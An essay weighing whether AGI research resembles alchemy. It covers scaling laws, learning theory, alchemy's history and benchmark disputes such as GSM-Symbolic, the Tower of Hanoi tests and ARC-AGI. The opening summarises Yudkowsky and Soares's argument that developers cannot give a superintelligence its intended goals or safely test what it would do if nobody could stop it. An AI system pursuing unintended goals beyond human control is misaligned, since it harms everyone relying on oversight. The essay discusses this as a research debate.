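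Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison with alchemy as a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and don't have to know how the weights produce the performance. They expect this method to produce superintelligence eventually, but they think developers lack the understanding needed to give it the goals they intend. Alchemists could learn from experiments that went wrong, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not survive its first serious mistake with superintelligence.

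Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on abilities being easier to test than goals. Developers can find out whether a system can write a program by asking it to, but they can't safely find out what a superintelligence would do if nobody could stop it. Better benchmarks would not remove this difficulty. The argument also requires that training usually produces the wrong goals, and that experience with weaker systems teaches too little about stronger ones. Without a theory, these claims are hard to establish or refute. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that the people taking the risk should have to show that it is small.

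### What scaling laws predict

The best evidence against the charge of alchemy is that developers can predict one important result of training, the model's error, before they pay for it. They use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate the error to the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used.

The error in these formulas is called the loss. It is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, and it equals the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

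One might expect the loss of such a complicated system to depend on hundreds of details. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that within a family of similar networks it follows a simple curve. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the final losses:

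$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The other terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

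DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the size penalty is 406.4 / 4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data penalty is 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore about 1.94, which means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one in seven. The table compares this prediction with those for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used a similar amount of computing, and for an imaginary model ten times Chinchilla's size with ten times its data.

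| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The formula implies that Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a smaller model, which did better. The model in the last row would reduce the loss by only 0.12 but take about a hundred times as much computing as Chinchilla, because computing rises with the product of parameters and tokens.

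However, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that the published formula fitted them badly. It also disagreed with two other methods in the original paper. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the published constants had added further bias. The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give Chinchilla a predicted loss of about 1.97, close to the original figure, but they raise the floor from 1.69 to about 1.82, which leaves much less room for improvement.

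The constants also depend on the training text. For Gopher's computing budget, the original formula recommends a model of 40 billion parameters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to a different collection of web text and got 70 billion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the general advice to increase model size and data together still holds when details of the analysis change.

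This looks more like normal science than alchemy. Researchers published a quantitative claim, others found the mistakes, and the corrected version agreed with independent methods. The constants vary with the text, but that is no more suspicious than some springs being stiffer than others. However, nobody derived the formula from an understanding of how networks learn, and other curves can fit as well or better. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula and compares it with Chinchilla's on the same training runs. In one comparison they are almost tied, accounting for 99.8 and 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss. In another, the new formula accounts for 99.5 per cent and Chinchilla's for only 95.4. Curves that agree where there is data can diverge far beyond it, where developers most want to use them. A spring also stops obeying its simple law when stretched too far, and you can't work out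 from the law where that happens.

### Why predicting loss is not predicting abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide a large change in one ability. Suppose that one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a hard multiplication problem. If a model masters these problems, raising the probability it gives the right answers from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.00005. Nobody would notice this change in the average or be able to infer from it that the model had learned to multiply.

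Long tasks complicate prediction further, because a modest improvement at each step can turn a model that is nearly useless at a task into one that is quite good at it. If a task has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the task about 12 per cent of the time, assuming that errors are independent and it can't correct them. At 98 per cent per step, it will succeed about 67 per cent of the time. Someone who knew how loss translated into success at each step could predict this improvement, but there is no general formula for that translation.

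Researchers can make a separate forecast for each ability. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a scaling law to each benchmark and finds that the best balance between model size and data differs slightly between benchmarks. According to its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation, and also predicted its results on some programming problems. But on one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

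These forecasts need a benchmark on which smaller models already show some progress, so they are least useful for abilities that no system has yet. The formulas above also describe only pretraining. Reinforcement learning and a better harness can change what a model does without changing its pretraining loss. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to forecast that the next model will predict text better, but the law gives no value of L at which AGI begins.

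### Is a theory on the way?

Simon and thirteen colleagues argue that a real theory of deep learning is now emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" because they expect it to resemble the physics of motion. They note that many physical laws, including Kepler's and Boyle's, began as patterns in data and were explained later. They also think neural networks are unusually well suited to study. While a physicist has to infer the forces at work in a distant star, researchers can record every weight at every step of a network's training and rerun the experiment.

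One of their examples, gradient descent in a simple valley whose lowest point is at x = 0, shows what such a theory can do. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature, which determines how steep the walls are. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so x jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and x gets farther away with each step. The boundary between the two behaviors is at c = 2/η, which is 20 here.

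When researchers train real networks in a simplified way, using all the data at every step, the curvature usually rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can now explain that it stops rising because the jumps from side to side push the weights towards regions of lower curvature. Their equations closely predict the path of the weights, but theorists still can't explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

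Theory has also helped with the learning rates that Chollet complained about. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size, which is very expensive for the largest models. By studying what happens as width goes to infinity, theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then find that rate on a small model and reuse it on a big one. The method works better at practical widths than theorists can yet explain.

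Researchers in another field, mechanistic interpretability, look inside trained networks for the parts that produce their behaviour. In one well-known case, they trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. They found that the networks represented each number as a position on a circle and added by combining rotations. Researchers have found many recognisable mechanisms in large models too, but Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. For example, researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal numbers, but nobody knows in general when that is true. Such findings can easily mislead, as with the probe that predicted inflation from sentences about doves.

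Simon and colleagues are enthusiastic about their field and want more people to join it, which makes their concessions more telling. They say that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning, and that no existing framework can reliably predict scaling-law exponents, such as Chinchilla's 0.34 and 0.28, from the data and the network's design. They write that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science", but they hope to see the main open problems solved within about ten years.

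Even then, learning mechanics would not settle whether these methods lead to AGI. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from psychology. A theory that predicted Chinchilla's exponents exactly would explain why the loss falls as it does, but researchers would still have to find out what a model with a given loss can do.

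## What was alchemy, and what would make the comparison hold?

Historians of science have found that alchemy was much closer to ordinary laboratory work than to the popular image of a robed magician or a swindler failing to make gold. Seventeenth-century writers used "alchemy" and "chemistry" for largely the same field, which historians now often call "chymistry". According to the historian William Newman's *The Problem of Alchemy* (2015), alchemists made pigments, salts, strong acids, distilled drinks and medicines, and refined and tested ores. Transmutation, the attempt to turn base metals such as lead into gold, was only one branch of the field.

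Some alchemists were very good at this work. According to *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, a Distillations review of a book by Lawrence Principe, they could use chlorine gas to make red crystals of gold chloride, a process that later chemists lost and did not rediscover until the late nineteenth century. Principe, a chemist and historian at Johns Hopkins University, has recreated alchemical processes in his laboratory. He told Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* that any chemistry professor today would be happy to hire some of the alchemists as technicians.

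### Why transmutation seemed reasonable

Alchemists thought that metals were compounds of mercury and sulphur in different proportions, so changing the proportions should change the metal. Mines seemed to confirm this, because lead ore often contained silver and silver ore often contained gold, as if heat and water underground were slowly turning cheap metals into precious ones. Alchemists hoped to copy this process.

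The new physics of the seventeenth century made transmutation seem more plausible, because if everything consists of the same matter in different arrangements, it should be possible to turn anything into anything. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, held this view of matter. Principe (2015) points out in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry* that Boyle was also convinced there was a philosophers' stone, a substance that alchemists thought would transmute metals.

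A 2017 essay in the business publication Quartz recounts that Boyle campaigned against an English law of 1404 that banned the "multiplication" of gold. After Boyle died, the philosopher John Locke, one of his executors, found a recipe for gold among his papers, wrote to Isaac Newton about it and began gathering the ingredients. Newton kept records of alchemical experiments for about thirty years. Newman told NOVA's *Magic or Mainstream Science?* that Newton was trying to make the philosophers' stone, but probably for power over nature rather than for money.

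### Patrons, frauds and the split from chemistry

Alchemy attracted frauds. In 1722 the French chemist Étienne-François Geoffroy described crucibles with false bottoms and hollow stirring rods, both used to hide gold. He copied most of this from a 1617 book, which an alchemist had written to help other alchemists tell true transmutations from false ones.

Alchemy also had rich patrons. Wilhelm Homberg, the chief chemist at the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris from 1691 to 1715, worked on transmutation throughout his career. The Duke of Orléans, the king's nephew, built a magnificent laboratory where he and Homberg tried to turn silver into gold by focusing sunlight through a huge lens. Homberg also claimed in print to have turned some mercury into gold.

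Within ten years of Homberg's death, gold-making had disappeared from respectable French chemistry. Principe finds no evidence that a decisive experiment or a better theory had refuted it. The theoretical objections had changed very little since the Middle Ages. He argues that the Academy's administrators, most of whom were not chemists, wanted chemistry to become a respectable profession and used ridicule to separate it from gold-making. Bernard de Fontenelle, the Academy's secretary, wrote after Homberg's death that Homberg had been "too capable to aspire to the Philosophers' Stone", although Homberg had published an account of trying to make silver from mercury with an oil distilled from human faeces.

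The change was slower elsewhere. Some senior Swedish chemists still hoped for transmutation in the 1750s. Even in Paris, some interest in it remained. A University of Warwick report (2018) on a lecture by Principe describes Théodore Tiffereau, a chemist and photographer who believed he had discovered the secret of transmutation in Mexico in 1842. The Academy set up a commission to investigate his claims.

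Chemists were therefore right in the 1720s to give up trying to make gold, though nobody could yet show why. Fontenelle dismissed alchemy because of the kind of people who believed in it, and he happened to be right. Anyone who dismisses AGI today for the same reason may or may not be right.

### How to make gold

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Gold has 79, mercury 80 and lead 82. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around the nucleus but don't change the number of protons. In a furnace at 2,000 °C, an atom's energy of motion averages about 0.3 electronvolts (a unit physicists use for single particles). Removing one proton from a lead nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts, so alchemists could not have turned lead into gold with a better recipe or a hotter furnace.

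In 1919 Ernest Rutherford reported the first experiment to change one element into another, though he did not know it had done so. He fired alpha particles, which have two protons each, at nitrogen and detected hydrogen nuclei. As the Linda Hall Library explains, his equipment could not show what had happened to the nitrogen. In 1925 his student Patrick Blackett used a cloud chamber, which makes the paths of particles visible, to show that the nitrogen had turned into oxygen. A nitrogen nucleus, which has seven protons, had absorbed the alpha particle's two and ejected one, leaving eight, the number in oxygen.

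Physicists at Harvard made gold in 1940 by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons (Jowett, 2025, *Alchemy by pure light*). In 1980, a team at Berkeley that included the Nobel laureate Glenn Seaborg fired carbon and neon nuclei at bismuth, which has 83 protons. Aleklett, Morrissey and colleagues (1980), in *The Energy Dependence of 209Bi Fragmentation in Relativistic Nuclear Collisions*, measured several radioactive forms of gold in the debris. Seaborg estimated that gold made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce, when the market price was about $560.

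In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported measurements of lead turning into gold. When two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light, their electromagnetic fields can knock three protons out of one nucleus. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* puts the total for 2015 to 2018 at about 86 billion gold nuclei, or 29 trillionths of a gram. The gold nuclei hit the equipment and broke up within a fraction of a second. According to Jowett, the purified lead costs more by weight than gold.

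### Can current methods reach the goal?

People who compare AGI with alchemy may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The most serious is that current methods can't produce AGI however far anyone takes them, just as no furnace could produce gold. Dreyfus made a similar claim about programs that break thought down into definite steps.

The claim is true today only if general intelligence requires something that trained neural networks can't supply at any scale, even with reinforcement learning and a good harness. Critics ought to say what that is, since past failures alone don't establish the claim. A system built with these methods that met a definition of AGI fixed in advance would refute the claim. If such systems kept acquiring abilities that critics had said they could never have, that would also count against it, though less decisively.

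Both sides also need to agree on what would count as a different method. A particle accelerator is clearly a different method from an alchemist's furnace, but it is less clear whether an LLM with a new kind of memory would be a different method from current LLMs. Without a shared definition, critics could make their claim impossible to refute by attributing every success to a new method, while defenders could make that claim much harder to support by counting anything that runs on a computer as the current method.

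Alchemists tried to combine the attributes of gold, such as its colour and softness, without knowing that these result from its atomic structure. The Quartz essay argues that AI researchers similarly collect attributes of intelligence, such as recognising faces and processing language, and hope that these will add up to real intelligence. It concludes that "you can't make intelligence from code".

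This is right about gold, but we can tell gold from a perfect-looking imitation by the number of protons in its atoms. It is not clear that intelligence has any comparable property beyond what a system can do. On most definitions of AGI, a system with all the right abilities would qualify whatever its structure. The essay also expects machines to translate languages and prove theorems, but describes these in advance as merely "impressive feats of computation", so it is hard to see what a machine could do that would count against the essay's argument.

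It also uses an example from Searle, who pointed out that a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza. But a computer simulation of someone adding two numbers produces a real sum. Intelligence seems more like addition than digestion if we judge it by the answers and decisions it produces.

### Does anyone know why the methods work?

Rahimi charged that researchers have methods that work but don't know why they work. This describes the alchemists imperfectly, because they had a theory. It explained what they saw in mines, but it was wrong. Their acids worked just as well as if the theory had been right, so success with acids could not expose the mistake.

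For the comparison to hold, AI developers would have to find their methods mainly by trial and error and be unable to explain from general principles why a method works or where it will stop working. The best evidence against it would be a theory that correctly predicted results, including failures, before anyone ran the experiments. A curve fitted to past results, such as a scaling law, is weaker evidence.

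Alchemists succeeded in making acids and failed to make gold, but didn't understand why in either case. They couldn't tell from their recipes in advance which of the two was possible. Similarly, an AI developer who has only recipes can't tell in advance what is possible, and neither can a critic who has only a list of past failures.

### Do belief and money keep the pursuit going?

Some people who call AGI alchemy mean that hopes of wealth or salvation keep the pursuit going whether or not the results justify it. The Quartz essay makes this point at the end, where it tells "AI-boosters, futurists, visionaries" to stop promising that everyone will be rich, but it offers no evidence about why people invest.

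The philosopher Lenn Goodman, in *Alchemy, Mythology, and Artificial Intelligence*, is more interested in belief. He connects ancient priests who called gods into statues with alchemists who hoped to create an artificial man, and with people today who hope to live for ever as software. One set of instructions for making such a man, in writings attributed to the Islamic alchemist Jābir ibn Ḥayyān, calls for a mould, clay, sperm, various drugs and a spinning sphere. The hopes are similar, but that doesn't show that the modern one is futile, since people dreamed of flying for thousands of years before they could do it.

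This claim holds only if results barely affect money and confidence. One would expect promoters to postpone their dates or redefine the goal after each failure, and investors to keep paying. The claim would be weaker if investors left after failures, if most of the money came from customers paying for what systems already do, or if systems regularly passed tests that independent people had set in advance.

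Bad motives wouldn't show that the research was worthless, and people who judge the goal correctly can still misjudge the research. In 1700 Homberg, who believed in transmutation, published a paper that Principe says laid the foundations for standardising the chemicals used in analysis. Fontenelle rightly rejected transmutation, but when he summarised the paper he missed its point and picked out a passing remark about using ground oyster shells as an antacid.

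### Do brains show that AGI is possible?

One possible answer to the comparison is that human brains have general intelligence, so if brains are physical systems, no law of nature forbids it. That answers the people who compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but not those who compare it to alchemy, because gold also existed and alchemists still could not make it.

The alchemists had what looked like a stronger argument of the same kind. They thought they could observe both gold and the process that made it, since ores seemed to ripen into gold underground. But the metals only occurred together, and none was turning into another. The gold had formed before the Earth, in events such as collisions between neutron stars. Its existence showed that some process could make gold, but not that alchemists could make it in a furnace.

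Making gold from another metal takes a nuclear reaction, but brains grow and learn through ordinary chemistry at body temperature, so general intelligence doesn't require anything as extreme. Evolution also produced brains without a theory of intelligence, which suggests that developers might not need one either. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and it selected animals for survival, whereas current networks are trained to predict text. Anyone who cites brains as evidence that current methods can work still has to show that these methods can reproduce whatever makes brains generally intelligent, or reach the same abilities in another way.

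### How would anyone know they were getting closer?

AI researchers can also point to benchmarks and other measures of progress, but alchemists had intermediate results that they took for progress too. Newton followed a recipe for "the net", a purple alloy of copper and antimony with a mesh-like surface, which alchemists regarded as a step towards transmutation. The alloy is real, and Newman has made something very similar in a modern laboratory. Newton's notebooks record other successes of this kind, and Newman thinks Newton clearly believed he was getting closer to the philosophers' stone. But none of his experiments changed the number of protons in an atom's nucleus, which is what transmutation requires.

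The writings attributed to Jābir use supposed intermediate successes in a similar way. They argue that alchemists who can make minerals, plants and animals should be able to add one more species, an artificial man, and that critics have no proof that this is impossible. About a thousand years later, Feigenbaum and Feldman also argued from lack of disproof, and Dreyfus parodied their argument.

Rutherford's experiment changed the number of protons in a nucleus, which is what anyone making gold from another element has to do, although it looked much less like progress towards gold than Newton's alloy did. It used an invisible gas and produced no precious metal. The CERN team could count the intermediate steps, because a lead nucleus becomes thallium when it loses one proton, mercury when it loses two, and gold when it loses three.

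Nobody has found a property that defines intelligence the way the number of protons defines gold, so AI researchers have to check their measures indirectly. If a benchmark tracks general ability, systems that improve on it should also get better at tasks their developers did not prepare them for. If only their scores rise, the benchmark is like Newton's alloy. AI researchers do have one advantage over the alchemists. Because generality comes in degrees, whereas an atom is either gold or not, they can find out which abilities each new system has gained and which it still lacks.

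## What evidence suggests that current methods fall short?

Critics of current methods make four main arguments. They say that LLMs fail on problems slightly different from those in their training, need far too much data and stop learning when training ends, know the physical world only from descriptions, and make elementary mistakes even though they can do expert-level tasks. Each argument rests on tests of particular models, and a newer model can overturn the result, so the date of each test matters a great deal.

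### Word problems with irrelevant details

In one word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that had learned to reason should find all the versions about equally easy. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the new versions, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The best models' scores hardly differed between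 the two sets, though, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not significant under another statistical test.

The irrelevant details did much more damage, as these percentages of correct answers show:

| Model | Ordinary versions | With an irrelevant detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

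Most models did no better when shown eight worked examples of the same question without the distracting detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of the time could not reason logically and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

That claim goes further than the evidence. The researchers didn't test any people on the questions, and pupils who have learned that every number in a maths problem is there for a reason might also subtract the kiwis. Some of the questions are also odd. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reasonable person might wonder whether to count the donated ones. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. When a question gave today's prices and mentioned that they had been 10 per cent lower last year, o1-preview calculated last year's bill, $261.90, instead of today's, $291.

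Even in 2024, the strongest reasoning model lost about 15 points where GPT-4o lost 32. Since then, evidence has mounted against the broad claim that LLMs can't do genuine mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the long-standing cycle double cover conjecture. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check line by line. Even if only the first of these claims is right, it is very hard to explain as copying steps from the training data. The narrower finding, that an irrelevant remark can lead a model to a wrong answer, applies to the models of 2024 and would need to be tested again on today's.

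### The illusion of thinking

In June 2025 another Apple team, with several of the same members, tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). The Tower of Hanoi caused the most argument. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

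Reasoning models did better than ordinary LLMs on puzzles of medium difficulty and slightly worse on some easy ones. Both kinds of model solved almost none of the hard ones. The researchers were surprised that the reasoning models wrote less working as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, although they had plenty of room left. They were also surprised that when they gave a model the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that it only had to carry it out, it still failed at about the same point.

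A reply appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes three main objections:

- A list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so the largest towers could not fit within the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. Some models said that they were cutting the list short.
- In another puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river without any actor being left with someone else's agent. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, this is impossible, and the study marked models down for not doing it.
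- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and dropped towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. But the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi began at seven or eight disks, and listing the 255 moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen also noticed that the models failed well before they reached their token limit, and suggested that they misjudged how many tokens they had left.

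The models apparently became less accurate at each step as the puzzle got bigger, which doesn't fit the idea that the collapse came only from small errors adding up over a long list of moves. With eight disks, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, which suggests an error rate of about one in 40. At that rate they would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time.

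The river crossing results are also hard for Lawsen to explain. With three pairs, the puzzle takes only 11 crossings, yet models mostly failed at it, often after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of it in training. The failures are fairly good evidence that these models relied on familiarity more than a person would.

Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models write programs. They compared this to a maths teacher asking for an integral by hand to see whether the student understands it. This is a reasonable way to test what a model can do unaided, but few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake either. By September 2026, models given the chance were writing their own tools. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, let GPT-6 Astra run code during a maze game, and Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for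 combat and a third to predict where the guards would go.

### Seven years of ARC-AGI

Since 2019, Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks have tested the same claim as the one-off Apple studies, using problems meant to be easy for people and unfamiliar to machines. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid.

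For five years, AI's low scores on the ARC puzzles were among critics' best evidence. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered a contest in 2020, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs. LLMs kept growing, but those that answered without step-by-step reasoning still did badly. Then, in 2024, programs that kept training during the test raised the winning score in the foundation's contest to 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer, also did well.

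Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People take about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with about 30 seconds in the original. The best commercial models first scored about 3 per cent and passed 90 per cent in 2026. Entrants in the official contest, who were limited to far less computing power, had reached only 24 per cent by the end of 2025, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*.

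The foundation is partly sceptical of the rise. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stands for. But while working on one, Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct colours. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. A developer could go further and have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The hidden puzzles would then be familiar to the model even though nobody had leaked them. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

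### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the option to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules the player discovered earlier. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing these games, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for official tests, and 55 private ones for the contest.

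The designers tried to prevent the usual shortcuts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers required that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps fail every level after the introductory one. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

The score depends on both whether the player wins and how many actions the player takes. About 500 members of the public took part in the human tests, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline receives a quarter of the credit for the level, and one that takes three times as many receives a ninth. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not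 lower the score.

People had solved every game, though not everyone solved them all. In March 2026, all the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. The foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach".

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with its Provider Adapter harness. The difference lies in what the model can keep from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit.

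| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the second harness beats Astra at maximum effort in the first by 34 points. It also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement between models released a few months apart.

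### What the harness gap shows

Astra's weights were the same in both tests, and neither harness gave it the rules of any game. So Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and plan with them, and most of the points it lost in the Standard harness involve keeping track of what it has learned. OpenAI had found the same with Sol in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

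It is unclear whether the second harness, the Provider Adapter, counts as help. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet has argued that if ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions or tools, an AGI should not need special handholding. ARC Prize likewise says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But the people in the human tests remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who lost all memory after every move, except for a page of notes, would probably do much worse than the human baseline. The Provider Adapter also uses general features that OpenAI designed for long tasks of any kind, not hints about the games.

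The 99.9 per cent score is therefore the fairer measure of Astra's ability at these games, while the 62.7 per cent score suggests a weakness in how it manages its own memory. This reasoning would not apply to a harness built for the benchmark. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent, but the result comes from a software vendor testing its own product.

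The result also disproved ARC Prize's prediction that an AI would need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. But Astra cost more than the human testers. If $18,817 covered one attempt at each of the 55 games, it cost about $340 a game, while the testers got about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

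Some doubts remain. The games have a clear win condition that software can check, so a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training, just as with the earlier puzzles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. If so, some of the earlier low scores came from difficulty in seeing a grid of numbers as a picture, and a rise in the score may partly reflect better perception. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but notes that the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Still, current systems can cope with some tasks they haven't seen before, which critics used to say LLMs could not do.

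### Learning from little data, and going on learning

A child hears or reads about 100 million words by the early teens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much, and later models have used more. Small models trained on as much text as a child encounters learn a good deal of English grammar, but far less about the world than a child does.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the quantity. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. A released model doesn't update its weights when a result differs from what it predicted, whereas a squirrel learns continually from such surprises. He therefore considers LLMs a dead end.

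Sutton also has experimental evidence that ordinary neural networks are bad at learning continually. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through 2,000 pairs. The pairs were about equally hard, but the network's accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the last, which is about what a far simpler method achieves. The network had gradually lost the ability to learn. When the researchers kept resetting a very small share of the least useful units to random values, the network went on learning well. This suggests that the problem is a fixable fault in the usual training procedure rather than a limit on neural networks. The networks were also tiny compared with an LLM.

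Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel the following month that AGI was about ten years away, partly because models can't remember what people teach them. He also complained that models learn very little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of working and is then told only whether its final answer was right, it receives at most one bit of information. The training procedure uses that bit to strengthen or weaken every step, including any mistakes in a successful attempt. A person would review the working to see which steps had helped.

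Demis Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030, but he thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary and says that current systems lack continual learning. So people whose forecasts for AGI differ by many years agree about this gap.

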